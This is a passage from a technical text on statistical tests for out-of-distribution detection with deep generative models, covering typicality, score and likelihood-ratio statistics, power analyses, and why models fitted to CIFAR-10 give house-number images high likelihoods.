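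$$p_\beta(x) \propto p_{\theta_0}(x)^\beta .$$

The fitted model is $\beta = 1$. Larger values concentrate the distribution where the density is already high, and smaller values spread it out. For $N(0, I_D)$, the result is $N(0, I_D/\beta)$, so $\beta$ controls the variance. At $\beta = 1$, the derivative of $\log p_\beta(x)$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\log p_{\theta_0}(x) + H$. If $V$ is the variance of the log-likelihood under the model, the Fisher information for a batch is $nV$, and the score statistic is

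$$S_S = \frac{\big(\sum_i (\log p_{\theta_0}(\tilde{x}_i) + H)\big)^2}{nV} = \frac{nT^2}{V} .$$

This ranks batches of a given size exactly as $T$ does.

Bishop's rule also fits this family. The Neyman–Pearson ratio $p_\beta(x)/p_{\theta_0}(x)$ is proportional to $p_{\theta_0}(x)^{\beta-1}$, which is largest where the density is lowest if $\beta < 1$ and where it is highest if $\beta > 1$. The most powerful single-point test therefore flags low likelihoods in the first case and high likelihoods in the second. An analyst who chooses the direction of rejection is also choosing an alternative, even without stating it.

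### Unequal tails

The absolute value gives the same score to equal distances above and below the entropy, which is reasonable only if the two tails are alike. Under $N(0, I_5)$, the squared length has a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has mean 5, a long upper tail and no values below 0. To reject 5% of clean points, the typicality test needs a threshold of 6.07 on $|\|x\|^2 - 5|$. The squared length can be at most 5 below the mean, so the test rejects only squared lengths above 11.07 and never flags the origin. At the same 5% level, it flags the origin only in eight or more dimensions.

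In *On two-sided p-values for non-symmetric distributions*, Kulinskaya (2008) analysed tests of the variance of six normal readings, where the same chi-squared distribution appears. The gap between the sample variance and its null value can be measured by a difference, which corresponds to typicality, or by a log ratio. Both measures are zero at the same point and grow on either side of it, but they lead to different two-sided tests.

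A common remedy is to compute the probability of each tail separately and double the smaller one. For a squared length of 0.5, the lower tail has probability 0.008, so the doubled p-value is 0.016. The typicality p-value is 0.099 because it also counts every squared length above 9.5. At the 5% level, the doubled test rejects squared lengths below 0.83 and above 12.83. It has power 0.86 against OOD points from $N(0, 0.1\,I_5)$, which cluster around the origin, while the typicality test has practically none. However, the doubled test doesn't reject squared lengths between 11.07 and 12.83, which the typicality test does.

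Zhou and Wright (2014), in *Hypothesis testing at the extremes*, found the same advantage in simulated tests of association like those used in genetics. When the null distribution was skewed, doubling the smaller tail probability gave more power, averaged over positive and negative effects, than taking the absolute value of the statistic. They add the condition that the investigator considers both directions equally plausible beforehand.

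For a normal model in 3,072 dimensions, the two tails of the log-likelihood distribution are nearly equal, and averaging over a batch makes them even closer to equal. But the log-likelihoods of real images under a deep model need not be symmetric, so the tails can still be unequal for single images.

### The procedure of 2019

Nalisnick and colleagues run the test as follows. The first four steps need no test data, so an analyst can complete them before deployment.

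1. Estimate the entropy by the average negative log-likelihood of the training data.
2. From clean data held out from training, draw $K$ batches of size $n$ at random with replacement. This is called *bootstrap* sampling.
3. Compute $T$ for each of these batches.
4. Take the 99% quantile of the $K$ values as the threshold, for a test at the 1% level.
5. Compute $T$ for the test batch and reject if it exceeds the threshold.

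A new batch size requires a new threshold, because averages over larger batches vary less. The held-out data matter because a model can overfit its training data and give them higher likelihoods than other clean data.

Step 1 estimates the model's true entropy only if the model fits well. Otherwise, $T$ compares the average log-likelihood of the test batch with that of the clean data, regardless of what the model's own samples look like. Bergamin and colleagues point out that it is then an MMD whose only feature is $\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$. With a Glow fitted to clothing images and the entropy estimated from the training average, the test detected 69% of ten-image batches and 100% of 25-image batches from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts. It detected none of either size when the entropy was estimated from model samples instead. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference mainly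 to the samples' likelihoods being more spread out than those of real images.

They used $K = 50$ and report that larger values made little difference. Still, the 99% quantile of 50 values lies between the two largest, so the threshold is imprecise. The test was intended to reject 1% of clean batches, but it rejected between 0% and 5%, depending on the model and batch size.

### Results by batch size

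The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test rejected.

| Model | Clean data | OOD data | $n = 2$ | $n = 10$ | $n = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Glow | Clothing | Digits | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
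| PixelCNN | Clothing | Digits | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN | Clothing | Letters | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VAE | Clothing | Letters | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Power rises quickly with batch size because the standard deviation of the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ while the gap between the clean and OOD means stays the same. If the OOD log-likelihoods are normal with the same spread as the clean ones but a mean 1.5 standard deviations higher, a test at the 1% level has power 0.14 for one point, 0.32 for two and 0.98 for ten.

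A larger batch can't help if the average negative log-likelihood of the OOD source equals $H$. As $n$ grows, $T$ approaches the distance between the two, which can be zero even for a source quite unlike the clean data. The PixelCNN's likelihoods for letters and clothing overlapped almost perfectly. An MMD test that used the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels rejected every batch of ten letters, so the model did contain usable information about them. With a Glow fitted to celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10, $T$ was even smaller for the OOD images than for clean test faces, so no threshold on $T$ could separate the two. When Glow was fitted to CIFAR-10 and tested on the similar photographs of CIFAR-100, the test rejected only about 20% of batches of 150.

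An ordinary two-sample $t$-test on the log-likelihoods gave almost the same results on natural images. For example, it rejected 44% of pairs of house-number images, compared with 42% for the typicality test. So the benefit comes mostly from looking at both tails, and little comes from the bootstrap. A test based on the Gaussian shell in Glow's latent space did much worse on house numbers, rejecting only 35% of batches of 25 under the CIFAR-10 model. This test leaves out the volume term of the likelihood, which typicality includes.

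### Single images and overlapping likelihoods

In Bomatter and colleagues' 2026 experiments with flow matching, single-image typicality had an AUROC of 0.790 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.105 for the log-likelihood. Its AUROC against CelebA was only 0.421.

A simple calculation explains most of this pattern. Suppose the clean and OOD log-likelihoods are normal with equal spread, and the entropy estimate sits at the clean mean. Let $A$ and $B$ be the distances of an OOD and a clean negative log-likelihood above that mean, and let $a$ be the AUROC of low likelihood, which is the probability that $A > B$. Typicality ranks the OOD image higher if $|A| > |B|$, or equivalently if $(A-B)(A+B) > 0$. The two factors are independent, and each is positive with probability $a$. They have the same sign with probability

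$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 .$$

For $a = 0.105$ this gives 0.812, close to the observed 0.790. An AUROC of 0.895 would give the same result, because the statistic ignores direction. This lowers the AUROC when low likelihood is already the right signal. If the log-likelihood has an AUROC of 0.6, the formula gives typicality only 0.52. In the experiments, typicality lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.954 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

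Under the CIFAR-10 model, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.496 for CelebA faces, from which the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.500 for typicality. The actual value was 0.421 because the two likelihood distributions overlap and the one for faces is more concentrated. Faces therefore tend to lie closer to the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10 photographs do. If both distributions were normal with the same centre, this AUROC would mean that the spread for faces was about 78% of the spread for photographs. Estimating the entropy from validation data instead of training data changed the AUROC only to 0.420.

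The method of shrinking the faces also affects this comparison. With one Glow fitted to CIFAR-10 and the same set of faces, Bergamin and colleagues obtained a typicality AUROC of 0.393 using bilinear interpolation, 0.622 using a third method, and 0.888 using nearest-pixel interpolation.

Even the AUROC of 0.790 for house numbers overstates how well a strict threshold would work. Some CIFAR-10 images have plain backgrounds and even higher likelihoods than the house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues show the 150 images with the highest typicality scores from the two test sets combined, and most are clean CIFAR-10 images of this kind, so an analyst who inspected only the most extreme cases would see mostly false alarms.

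### A benchmark on brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested typicality on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They fitted a flow-matching model to two-second segments from 19 electrodes, using a hospital dataset with more than 2,300 participants. They created OOD data by altering clean test segments to imitate faults such as a wrong sampling rate, mixed-up electrodes or a wrong filter setting. The table compares the observed AUROCs for single segments with those given by the formula above.

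| Alteration | Low likelihood | Typicality | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 125 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.534 |
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.755 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.523 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
| Voltages measured relative to one electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.905 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.535 |
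| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.969 |

As with images, simple signals had high likelihoods. Completely flat segments had the highest, and segments with large artefacts had the lowest. Weakening the high frequencies smooths the signal and raises its likelihood, so Bishop's rule ranked nearly every altered segment as less suspicious than a clean one. Typicality reversed this ranking. Shuffling the channels lowered the likelihood instead, and typicality did worse than Bishop's rule. For slight alterations, typicality was close to chance. A second hospital dataset gave similar results.

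The alterations are artificial, and real faults may combine several of them. But the results show that low likelihood can also fail on data other than photographs, and that typicality can partly correct the failure there too. Typicality still misses much of what a test on the same model's latent vectors can detect. That test had an AUROC of 0.947 for the 125 Hz recordings and 0.754 for the two swapped channels. Bhumika K and colleagues similarly criticize typicality, likelihood ratios and likelihood regret for reducing everything the model has learned to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood.

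## Which departures the tests can detect

A statistic that reduces a point to a single number can only detect departures that change the distribution of that number, so every such statistic favours some OOD sources over others. If the source distribution is known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that the likelihood ratio is the most powerful statistic.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Clean data fall in infinitely many possible rejection regions with probability 5%, and each of these regions gives a test at the 5% level. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, pointed out that this makes false alarms easy to control. It is harder to find the region that most often leads to rejection when the null hypothesis is false.

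Let $p$ be the density under the null and $q$ the density under a single alternative. According to the lemma, of all regions with false-alarm probability $\alpha$, the one with the highest power is

$$R = \{x : q(x)/p(x) > c\},$$

where $c$ is chosen so that $R$ has probability $\alpha$ under $p$. To see why, compare $R$ with another region $R'$ of the same probability under $p$. The part of $R$ outside $R'$ and the part of $R'$ outside $R$ have equal probability under $p$. In the first part $q$ exceeds $c$ times $p$, and in the second it does not, so replacing the second part with the first can only raise the power.

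For the stuck instrument, whose readings have a standard deviation of 1/6 instead of 1, the ratio is largest at zero. The best test at the 5% level rejects when $|x| < 0.063$ and detects 29% of the stuck readings. The usual test, $|x| > 1.96$, detects practically none of them.

Bishop's rule of flagging low density is therefore the best test if $q$ is constant or, as in the previous section, a flattened version of the clean density. It is optimal at every significance level only if $q/p$ falls as $p$ rises, so points with equal clean density must also have equal density under the alternative. A mean shift in $N(\theta, I_D)$ violates this condition because points at the same distance from the origin have equal clean density, but those in the direction of the shift have higher density under the alternative.

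### A change of coordinates

An alternative distribution that is uniform in one coordinate system is generally not uniform in another. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) starts from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an object is judged anomalous should not depend on which invertible representation is used to record it, a principle that density-based rules violate.

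Suppose the instrument's software stores $z = \mathrm{erf}(x)$ instead of the reading $x$. The error function, erf, is a standard increasing function that squeezes the whole line into the interval from −1 to 1. By the change-of-variables formula, a clean reading has density

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|dz/dx|} = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}}{2e^{-x^2}/\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.354\, e^{x^2/2}$$

in the new coordinate. The density is now lowest at $x = 0$ and about 90 times higher at $x = 3$. Bishop's rule at the 5% level flags readings with $|x| < 0.063$, which is the best region against the stuck instrument. A flat distribution of $z$ corresponds to $N(0, \tfrac{1}{2})$ for $x$, so by changing the coordinate, the analyst has exchanged a widely spread alternative for a concentrated one.

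Le Lan and Dinh show that stretching a single coordinate by the right amount at each point can give the points almost any desired densities. A suitable map also turns any strictly positive density on a convex space into a uniform one on a cube. Every point then has density 1, so the typicality statistic is zero for every batch. Even if the distribution is fixed in advance, in two or more dimensions an invertible map can leave it unchanged while swapping the positions, and so the densities, of two chosen points. Knowing that a flow's latent vectors follow $N(0, I)$ is therefore not enough to determine which inputs are outliers.

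In one of their examples, nearly all pixels of an image are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. People see the white pixels as the anomalies. But the white pixels occupy a region of colour space with a thousandth of the volume of the black region, so they have the same density as the black pixels. Only the grey pixels have low density, and both Bishop's rule and single-point typicality flag them.

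A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, and also because the analyst has to state how anomalies are distributed instead of leaving that to the choice of coordinates. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method rather than just a fix.

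The argument proves that low density is meaningful only relative to a representation, but it doesn't prove that pixel values are a bad representation. Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely distort inputs to confuse a detector, though cameras and image processing alter the representation without that intent. An analyst can set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate in any coordinates, so the choice of coordinates affects only the test's power.

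### No statistic works against every source

Zhang and colleagues proved that no statistic computed on single points can beat chance against every OOD source, even with perfect knowledge of the clean distribution. An analyst who doesn't know $q$ therefore can't choose a single-point statistic that is guaranteed to beat chance.

Their proof constructs an OOD source for any given statistic $\phi$. It starts from the clean distribution and groups the points by their value of $\phi$. Within each group, it moves some probability from one subset to the rest, keeping the group's total unchanged. The new distribution differs from the clean one, but $\phi$ has the same distribution under both. The power therefore equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is 0.5.

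If clean data follow $N(0, I_2)$, points with the same log-likelihood lie on a circle around the origin. Zhang and colleagues draw a clean point and flip the sign of its second coordinate if the two coordinates have different signs. The new points fill only two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the origin have the same distribution as before, so neither a log-likelihood test nor a typicality test can detect the change.

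The theorem depends on several premises:

- **The test uses one point.** Tests on batches can do more, because repeated draws reveal more of the distribution.
- **The statistic comes first.** The construction yields a source for each statistic, not one source that defeats all of them. In the example, a test that rejects large values of the product $x_1x_2$ has power 10% at the 5% level.
- **Different points share a value.** If the statistic is the reading $x$ itself, each group contains only one point, and there is no probability to move.
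- **Any other distribution counts as OOD.** If only mean shifts of $N(0, I_D)$ count, the score test has power above its level against all of them.

The third premise matters less than it seems, because a test at the 5% level accepts a region that holds 95% of clean data, and a source confined to that region never triggers an alarm. This is true even when the statistic is one-to-one. For example, a test that uses $x$ itself and rejects when $x > 1.645$ never rejects a source that produces only negative readings.

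So a guarantee requires a restriction on the alternatives. Some tests for batches come with a weaker promise called *consistency*, which means that the power against any fixed alternative tends to 1 as the batch grows. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, shows how little this says about a batch of a given size. He considers a normal model with a possible shift in any of many perpendicular directions. If $\beta_i$ is the greatest distance between the power and the level $\alpha$ for shifts of length up to $K$ along direction $i$, then every test satisfies

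$$\sum_i \beta_i^2 \le \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of directions, so high power in some directions limits the power a test can have in the others. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 1.645$, the right-hand side is 0.66. A power of 50% in one direction adds $(0.50 - 0.05)^2 = 0.2025$ to the left-hand side, so no test can reach 50% in more than three perpendicular directions. A test with equal power in 3,072 perpendicular directions can reach at most 6.5% in each.

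For batches of $n$ points, the same bound holds if the shifts shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Janssen concludes that statisticians should learn which alternatives their tests detect best and choose a test that suits the application. A test meant for all alternatives also detects some better than others, but its user may not know which.

### The cost of an unknown direction

The family $N(\theta, I_D)$ with $D = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a small colour image, shows how much power an analyst loses by not knowing the direction of a shift. Suppose first that the OOD source has mean $\mu$ and the analyst knows the direction of $\mu$. By the lemma, the best test projects the point onto this direction and rejects when the result exceeds 1.645. Its power is $\Phi(\|\mu\| - 1.645)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A shift of length 1.645 therefore gives 50%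 power in any number of dimensions.

If the direction of the shift is unknown, the score test uses $\|x\|^2$. For clean points, this has mean 3,072 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2D} \approx 78$, so the 5% threshold is about 3,202. A shift $\mu$ raises the mean by $\|\mu\|^2$, so 50% power requires $\|\mu\|^2 \approx 131$, or a shift of length about 11.4. At a shift of length 1.645, the power is only 5.4%.

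Changing the statistic can't fix this. If every direction is equally probable, the density of the alternative depends only on $\|x\|$, and its ratio to the clean density rises with $\|x\|$. By the lemma, the score test has the highest average power over all directions, but the shift it requires still grows approximately as $1.5\,D^{1/4}$. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, gives the same fourth-root rate for tests that maximize power in the worst direction.

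A shift of 11.4 spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates moves each one by only 0.21 standard deviations. So the score test can detect a change too small to see in any one pixel if the change affects most pixels. The test performs poorly when the change is confined to a few coordinates. An error of eight standard deviations in one pixel would be obvious to anyone checking that pixel, but it adds only 64 to a statistic that normally varies by 78.

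Testing a batch of $n$ points together makes smaller shifts detectable. The score statistic depends on the batch mean, whose random variation shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the smallest shift it can detect shrinks at the same rate. The typicality test averages the squared lengths of the points. The random variation of this average also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but a shift of $\mu$ raises the average by $\|\mu\|^2$, so the smallest detectable shift shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. The table gives the shift needed for 50% power at the 5% level.

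| Batch size | Direction known | Score test | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

With about 48 points, the score test matches what a test with a known direction achieves with a single point.

### Points with only positive coordinates

In the half-normal example of Bergamin and colleagues, OOD points are clean points with every coordinate replaced by its absolute value. This separates the two statistics completely, because it raises the mean of each coordinate from 0 to $\mu = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ but leaves its mean square at 1.

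For two points, Bergamin and colleagues write the score statistic as $\|\tilde{x}_1 + \tilde{x}_2\|^2$, without dividing by the batch size. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{x}_1+\tilde{x}_2\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{x}_1\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{x}_2\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde{x}_1 \cdot \tilde{x}_2] = 2D + 2D\mu^2 .$$

The last term is zero for clean points. With $D = 3{,}072$, the expected statistic rises from 6,144 to about 10,055. This increase, $2D\mu^2$, is about 25 times the standard deviation for clean pairs, so the test almost never misses such a pair.

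The typicality test uses only $\|\tilde{x}_1\|^2 + \|\tilde{x}_2\|^2$, which is the same with or without the signs, so its power at the 5% level is 5% for any batch size. More generally, Nalisnick and colleagues state that their test is consistent unless the typical set of the OOD source lies inside that of the model. A model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which leaves more room for such a source.

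Neither test can detect a single half-normal point, since for $n = 1$ both depend only on $\|\tilde{x}\|$. Yet all 3,072 of its coordinates are positive, which has probability $2^{-3072}$ for a clean point. Counting positive coordinates would detect it, and so would the test by Bomatter and colleagues that compares the distribution of a latent vector's coordinates with $N(0,1)$. But that comparison ignores the order of the coordinates, so a clean vector sorted from smallest to largest would pass it and fail only their check for correlations.

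Testing real images in pairs improves detection less than it does in the half-normal example. With a PixelCNN++ fitted to clothing and tested on digits, Bergamin and colleagues found that going from one image to two raised the AUROC of typicality from 0.758 to 0.908 and that of the score statistic from 0.938 to 0.985. With a PixelCNN++ fitted to CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC of typicality rose from 0.650 to 0.772, but that of the score statistic rose only from 0.707 to 0.724. The score test benefits from a batch when the gradients of its points have similar directions. The gain on house numbers may be small because their gradients under this model, though larger than those of photographs, point in varied directions, as they do for draws from a source with the right mean but too large a variance.

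### Why house numbers get high likelihoods

Which tests to trust on images depends partly on why models fitted to CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Researchers have proposed four explanations, some of which could be true together.

Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that typicality could explain why the model assigns high likelihood to images of house numbers. The images could lie in a region of high density but almost no probability, like the area near the origin under $N(0, I_D)$ when $D$ is large. This would also explain why the model never generates them. If so, low likelihood would be the wrong criterion for detecting out-of-distribution data, even with a perfect model.

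Zhang and colleagues object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Suppose 100 independent bits are each 1 with probability 0.75. The typical set contains sequences with about 75 ones, so it excludes the all-ones sequence. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so being small and highly probable doesn't single out the typical set. The objection weakens typicality as a definition of OOD but not as a test, because the typicality statistic is still good at detecting sources that are either more concentrated or less concentrated than the clean data.

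Their explanation is error in the fitted model, and they show that a small error is enough to make OOD images more probable than clean ones. Suppose the clean distribution is uniform over a million images and the model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 OOD images. Each OOD image then has probability $10^{-6}$, while each clean image has $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. The model still generates a clean image 99% of the time, and its average negative log-likelihood on clean data rises only from 13.82 to 13.83, so checking its samples or held-out likelihood would not reveal the problem.

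Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ to give clothing high likelihoods and digits low ones. The AUROC for digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The network can therefore represent a density that separates the two, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training didn't produce one. Training this way requires examples of the OOD data.

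The explanation assumes that the clean source never produces house numbers, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge cannot be tested. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the images would make the density positive everywhere. That is correct, but the density can still be tiny. If a house number differs from every clean photograph by ten grey levels per value (root mean square), noise with a standard deviation of one grey level gives it a density only $e^{-153{,}600}$ times the peak of the noise distribution. The noise therefore removes the exact zero but does not make a high true density plausible.

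Many researchers point to low-level image features to explain why models err in favour of house numbers in particular, which error alone doesn't explain. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that replacing Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones improved detection but worsened the likelihoods. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a simple test of linear correlations between pixel values can often separate the clean and OOD images in common benchmarks. Much of the difference between these datasets is therefore in low-level statistics, so a good benchmark result doesn't show that a detector responds to what the images depict.

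Evidence from ensembles also favours a systematic cause. If the high likelihoods came from errors that vary between training runs, separately trained models should assign different likelihoods to the same house-number image. Bomatter and colleagues trained five flows from different starting values and measured the variance of each image's log-likelihood across the five. The distributions of this variance for clean and OOD images overlapped heavily. A score that subtracts the variance from the average log-likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.332 for house numbers.

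Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a model can assign high density to images it never generates, and why the failure mostly runs in one direction. They assume that images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and that simpler images lie near surfaces of lower dimension. Their illustration is a mixture of two normal distributions in three dimensions:

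| Component | Weight | Standard deviations | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $1-\delta$ | $\sigma, \sigma, \varepsilon$ | thin sheet |
| OOD | $\delta$ | $\varepsilon, \sigma, \varepsilon$ | thin thread |

The density at the centre of the thread is about $\delta\sigma/\varepsilon$ times that at the centre of the sheet. With $\delta = 0.001$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the thread is ten times as dense but produces only one sample in a thousand. If the two surfaces differ by $k$ dimensions instead of one, this factor becomes $\delta(\sigma/\varepsilon)^k$. For $k = 100$ and $\sigma/\varepsilon = 10$, the OOD component could have a weight of $10^{-50}$ and still be $10^{50}$ times as dense.

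In the opposite case, the OOD images are more complex and occupy more volume. A model that gave them high density would also have to give them a lot of probability, and it would then generate them. This fits the finding that a Glow trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers. It also fits the results on corrupted images, where blurring raised the likelihood and adding noise lowered it.

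Kamkari and colleagues turn this into a detector that accepts a point only if both its likelihood and the estimated local dimension of the model's surface are high. They report that it matches or beats the best methods that use the same models. Bomatter and colleagues object that estimating this dimension for a flow requires the full matrix of derivatives, which takes too much computation for current flow-matching models.

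The geometric account explains how a model can make such an error with almost no penalty, and the account based on low-level features suggests why the error affects images of house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, and both fit the view that the fitted model is wrong. Together they are more convincing than an explanation based on typicality under the true distribution. Zhang and colleagues can also explain why the typicality statistic succeeds, so its success doesn't settle which explanation is right. If a model mistakenly gives OOD images higher likelihoods than clean ones, their likelihoods will be far from the clean average, whatever the true density is.

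### Points chosen by an adversary

The power calculations above all assume that OOD points come from a fixed source. An attacker can instead inspect the test and choose a point that passes. A test at the 5% level accepts 95% of clean data, but the level does not limit which other points the test accepts.

In the family $N(\theta, I_D)$, any nonzero vector can be made to pass both tests by rescaling it to length $\sqrt{D}$. Its typicality statistic is then exactly zero, and with $D = 3{,}072$ its score statistic is 3,072, well below the threshold of 3,202. For a batch of two consisting of such a vector $x$ and $-x$, the score statistic is also zero because the vectors sum to zero. For a deep model, an attacker can search numerically for changes to an image that lower the statistic. Adding more tests makes the search harder, but if their combined level is 5%, the region that passes all of them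 still contains 95% of clean data.

A test's false-alarm rate is measured only on clean data, so an attacker can evade the test without changing that rate. Le Lan and Dinh warn that their constructions allow bad actors to manipulate a detector without modifying the learned model. For example, an attacker who controls the preprocessing could apply the map that swaps two chosen points and preserves the clean distribution. The detector would then receive an ordinary clean point in place of the attacker's outlier. Clean inputs would follow the same distribution as before, so the false-alarm rate would remain exactly 5%, and monitoring it would not reveal the attack.

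## P-values from theory or from the model's own samples

The power calculations for $N(\theta, I_D)$ could use exact thresholds because $\|x\|^2$ has a standard distribution under that model. For other models, the analyst needs another way to find the statistic's distribution under the null. Classical theory provides one for large batches. A more direct way is to draw samples from the generative model and compute the statistic on them.

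### The chi-square limit

Under the model null, the gradient $g$ of a batch is a sum of $n$ independent gradients with mean zero. Each has covariance $I_1$, the Fisher information for one point. By the central limit theorem, $g/\sqrt{n}$ approaches a normal distribution with this covariance as $n$ grows. The score statistic,

$$S_S = g^T (n I_1)^{-1} g,$$

therefore approaches a sum of $P$ squared independent standard normal variables, where $P$ is the number of parameters. This is the chi-squared distribution with $P$ degrees of freedom. The likelihood ratio, Wald and gradient statistics have the same limit because they agree with the score statistic in large batches. For the likelihood ratio, the result is called Wilks' theorem.

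The limit requires that different parameters give different distributions, that the log-likelihood changes smoothly with the parameters, and that the Fisher information is invertible (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019, *Universal Inference*). The batch must also be large, the true parameter must not lie on the edge of the parameter space, and the model must be correct.

The chi-squared distribution is exact even for one point in the family $N(\theta, I_D)$, but not in the family $N(0,\sigma^2)$. For a single point $x$ and a fitted value of $\sigma = 1$, the score statistic in the second family is $(x^2-1)^2/2$. The chi-squared threshold for a 5% test, 3.84, gives a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, which is close enough. But the threshold for a 1% test gives 3.1%, and the threshold for a 0.1% test gives 1.7%, seventeen times the stated level. An analyst who tests thousands of points needs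 these small levels to keep the number of false alarms low.

### Many parameters and few points

*On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2020) includes a test with the same null as an OOD test with a fitted normal model, namely that the mean vector and covariance matrix both equal specified values. For this test, the chi-square limit of the likelihood ratio holds if and only if the dimension grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of points in the batch. According to the paper's correction factor for finite samples, a nominal 5% test on 100 points rejects a true null about 8% of the time in ten dimensions (65 parameters) and about 21% of the time in twenty (230 parameters). If the batch has no more points than dimensions, the likelihood ratio doesn't exist, because the refitted covariance matrix is singular.

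The chi-square approximation can hold for models with more parameters when the test concerns only one of them. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) proves that the statistic for a single coefficient still has a chi-square limit as long as the number of parameters becomes negligible relative to the number of data points. But an OOD test with a deep model concerns all the weights at once and often uses a single image.

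For a Glow network with 44 million weights, the chi-squared distribution has a mean of 44 million and a standard deviation of about 9,400. A clean image would get a p-value of practically 0 if its score statistic were 1% above the mean, and practically 1 if it were 1% below. But all 44 million entries of the gradient depend on the same 3,072 pixel values, so there is no reason to expect their squares to average out this precisely. Bergamin and colleagues take the p-values for their score statistic from held-out clean data instead of the chi-squared limit.

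### Singular models

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) calls a model *regular* if its parameters are identifiable and its Fisher information is positive definite, and *strictly singular* otherwise. Logistic regression is regular whenever its input varies, but neural networks generally are not, and *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) treats this as what distinguishes them from standard parametric models. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes that mixtures and almost all other models with hidden structure are also singular. No quadratic function approximates the log-likelihood of a singular model near its best parameters, so the expansion behind the four statistics is not valid. Watanabe concludes that hypothesis testing for these models needs a new theory.

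The mildest consequence is that the analyst uses the wrong number of degrees of freedom. The family $N(ab, 1)$ has two parameters but contains the same distributions as $N(\mu, 1)$, so its likelihood ratio statistic has one degree of freedom. An analyst who counts two and uses the matching 5% threshold, 5.99, gets a false-alarm rate of 1.4% instead of 5% and loses power. For a deep model, the right number is usually unknown.

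In other cases, the limit isn't a chi-squared distribution. Rynkiewicz (2010), in *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, studied regression networks with one hidden layer. If the network has exactly as many hidden units as the process that generated the data, the likelihood ratio has the usual limit. If it has more, and the weights are bounded, the limit is the maximum of infinitely many squared normal variables, one for each way the extra units could improve the fit. Rynkiewicz also cites a result by Fukumizu showing that, with unbounded weights, the statistic can grow at least as fast as $\log n$. When it does, no fixed threshold controls the false-alarm rate for large batches.

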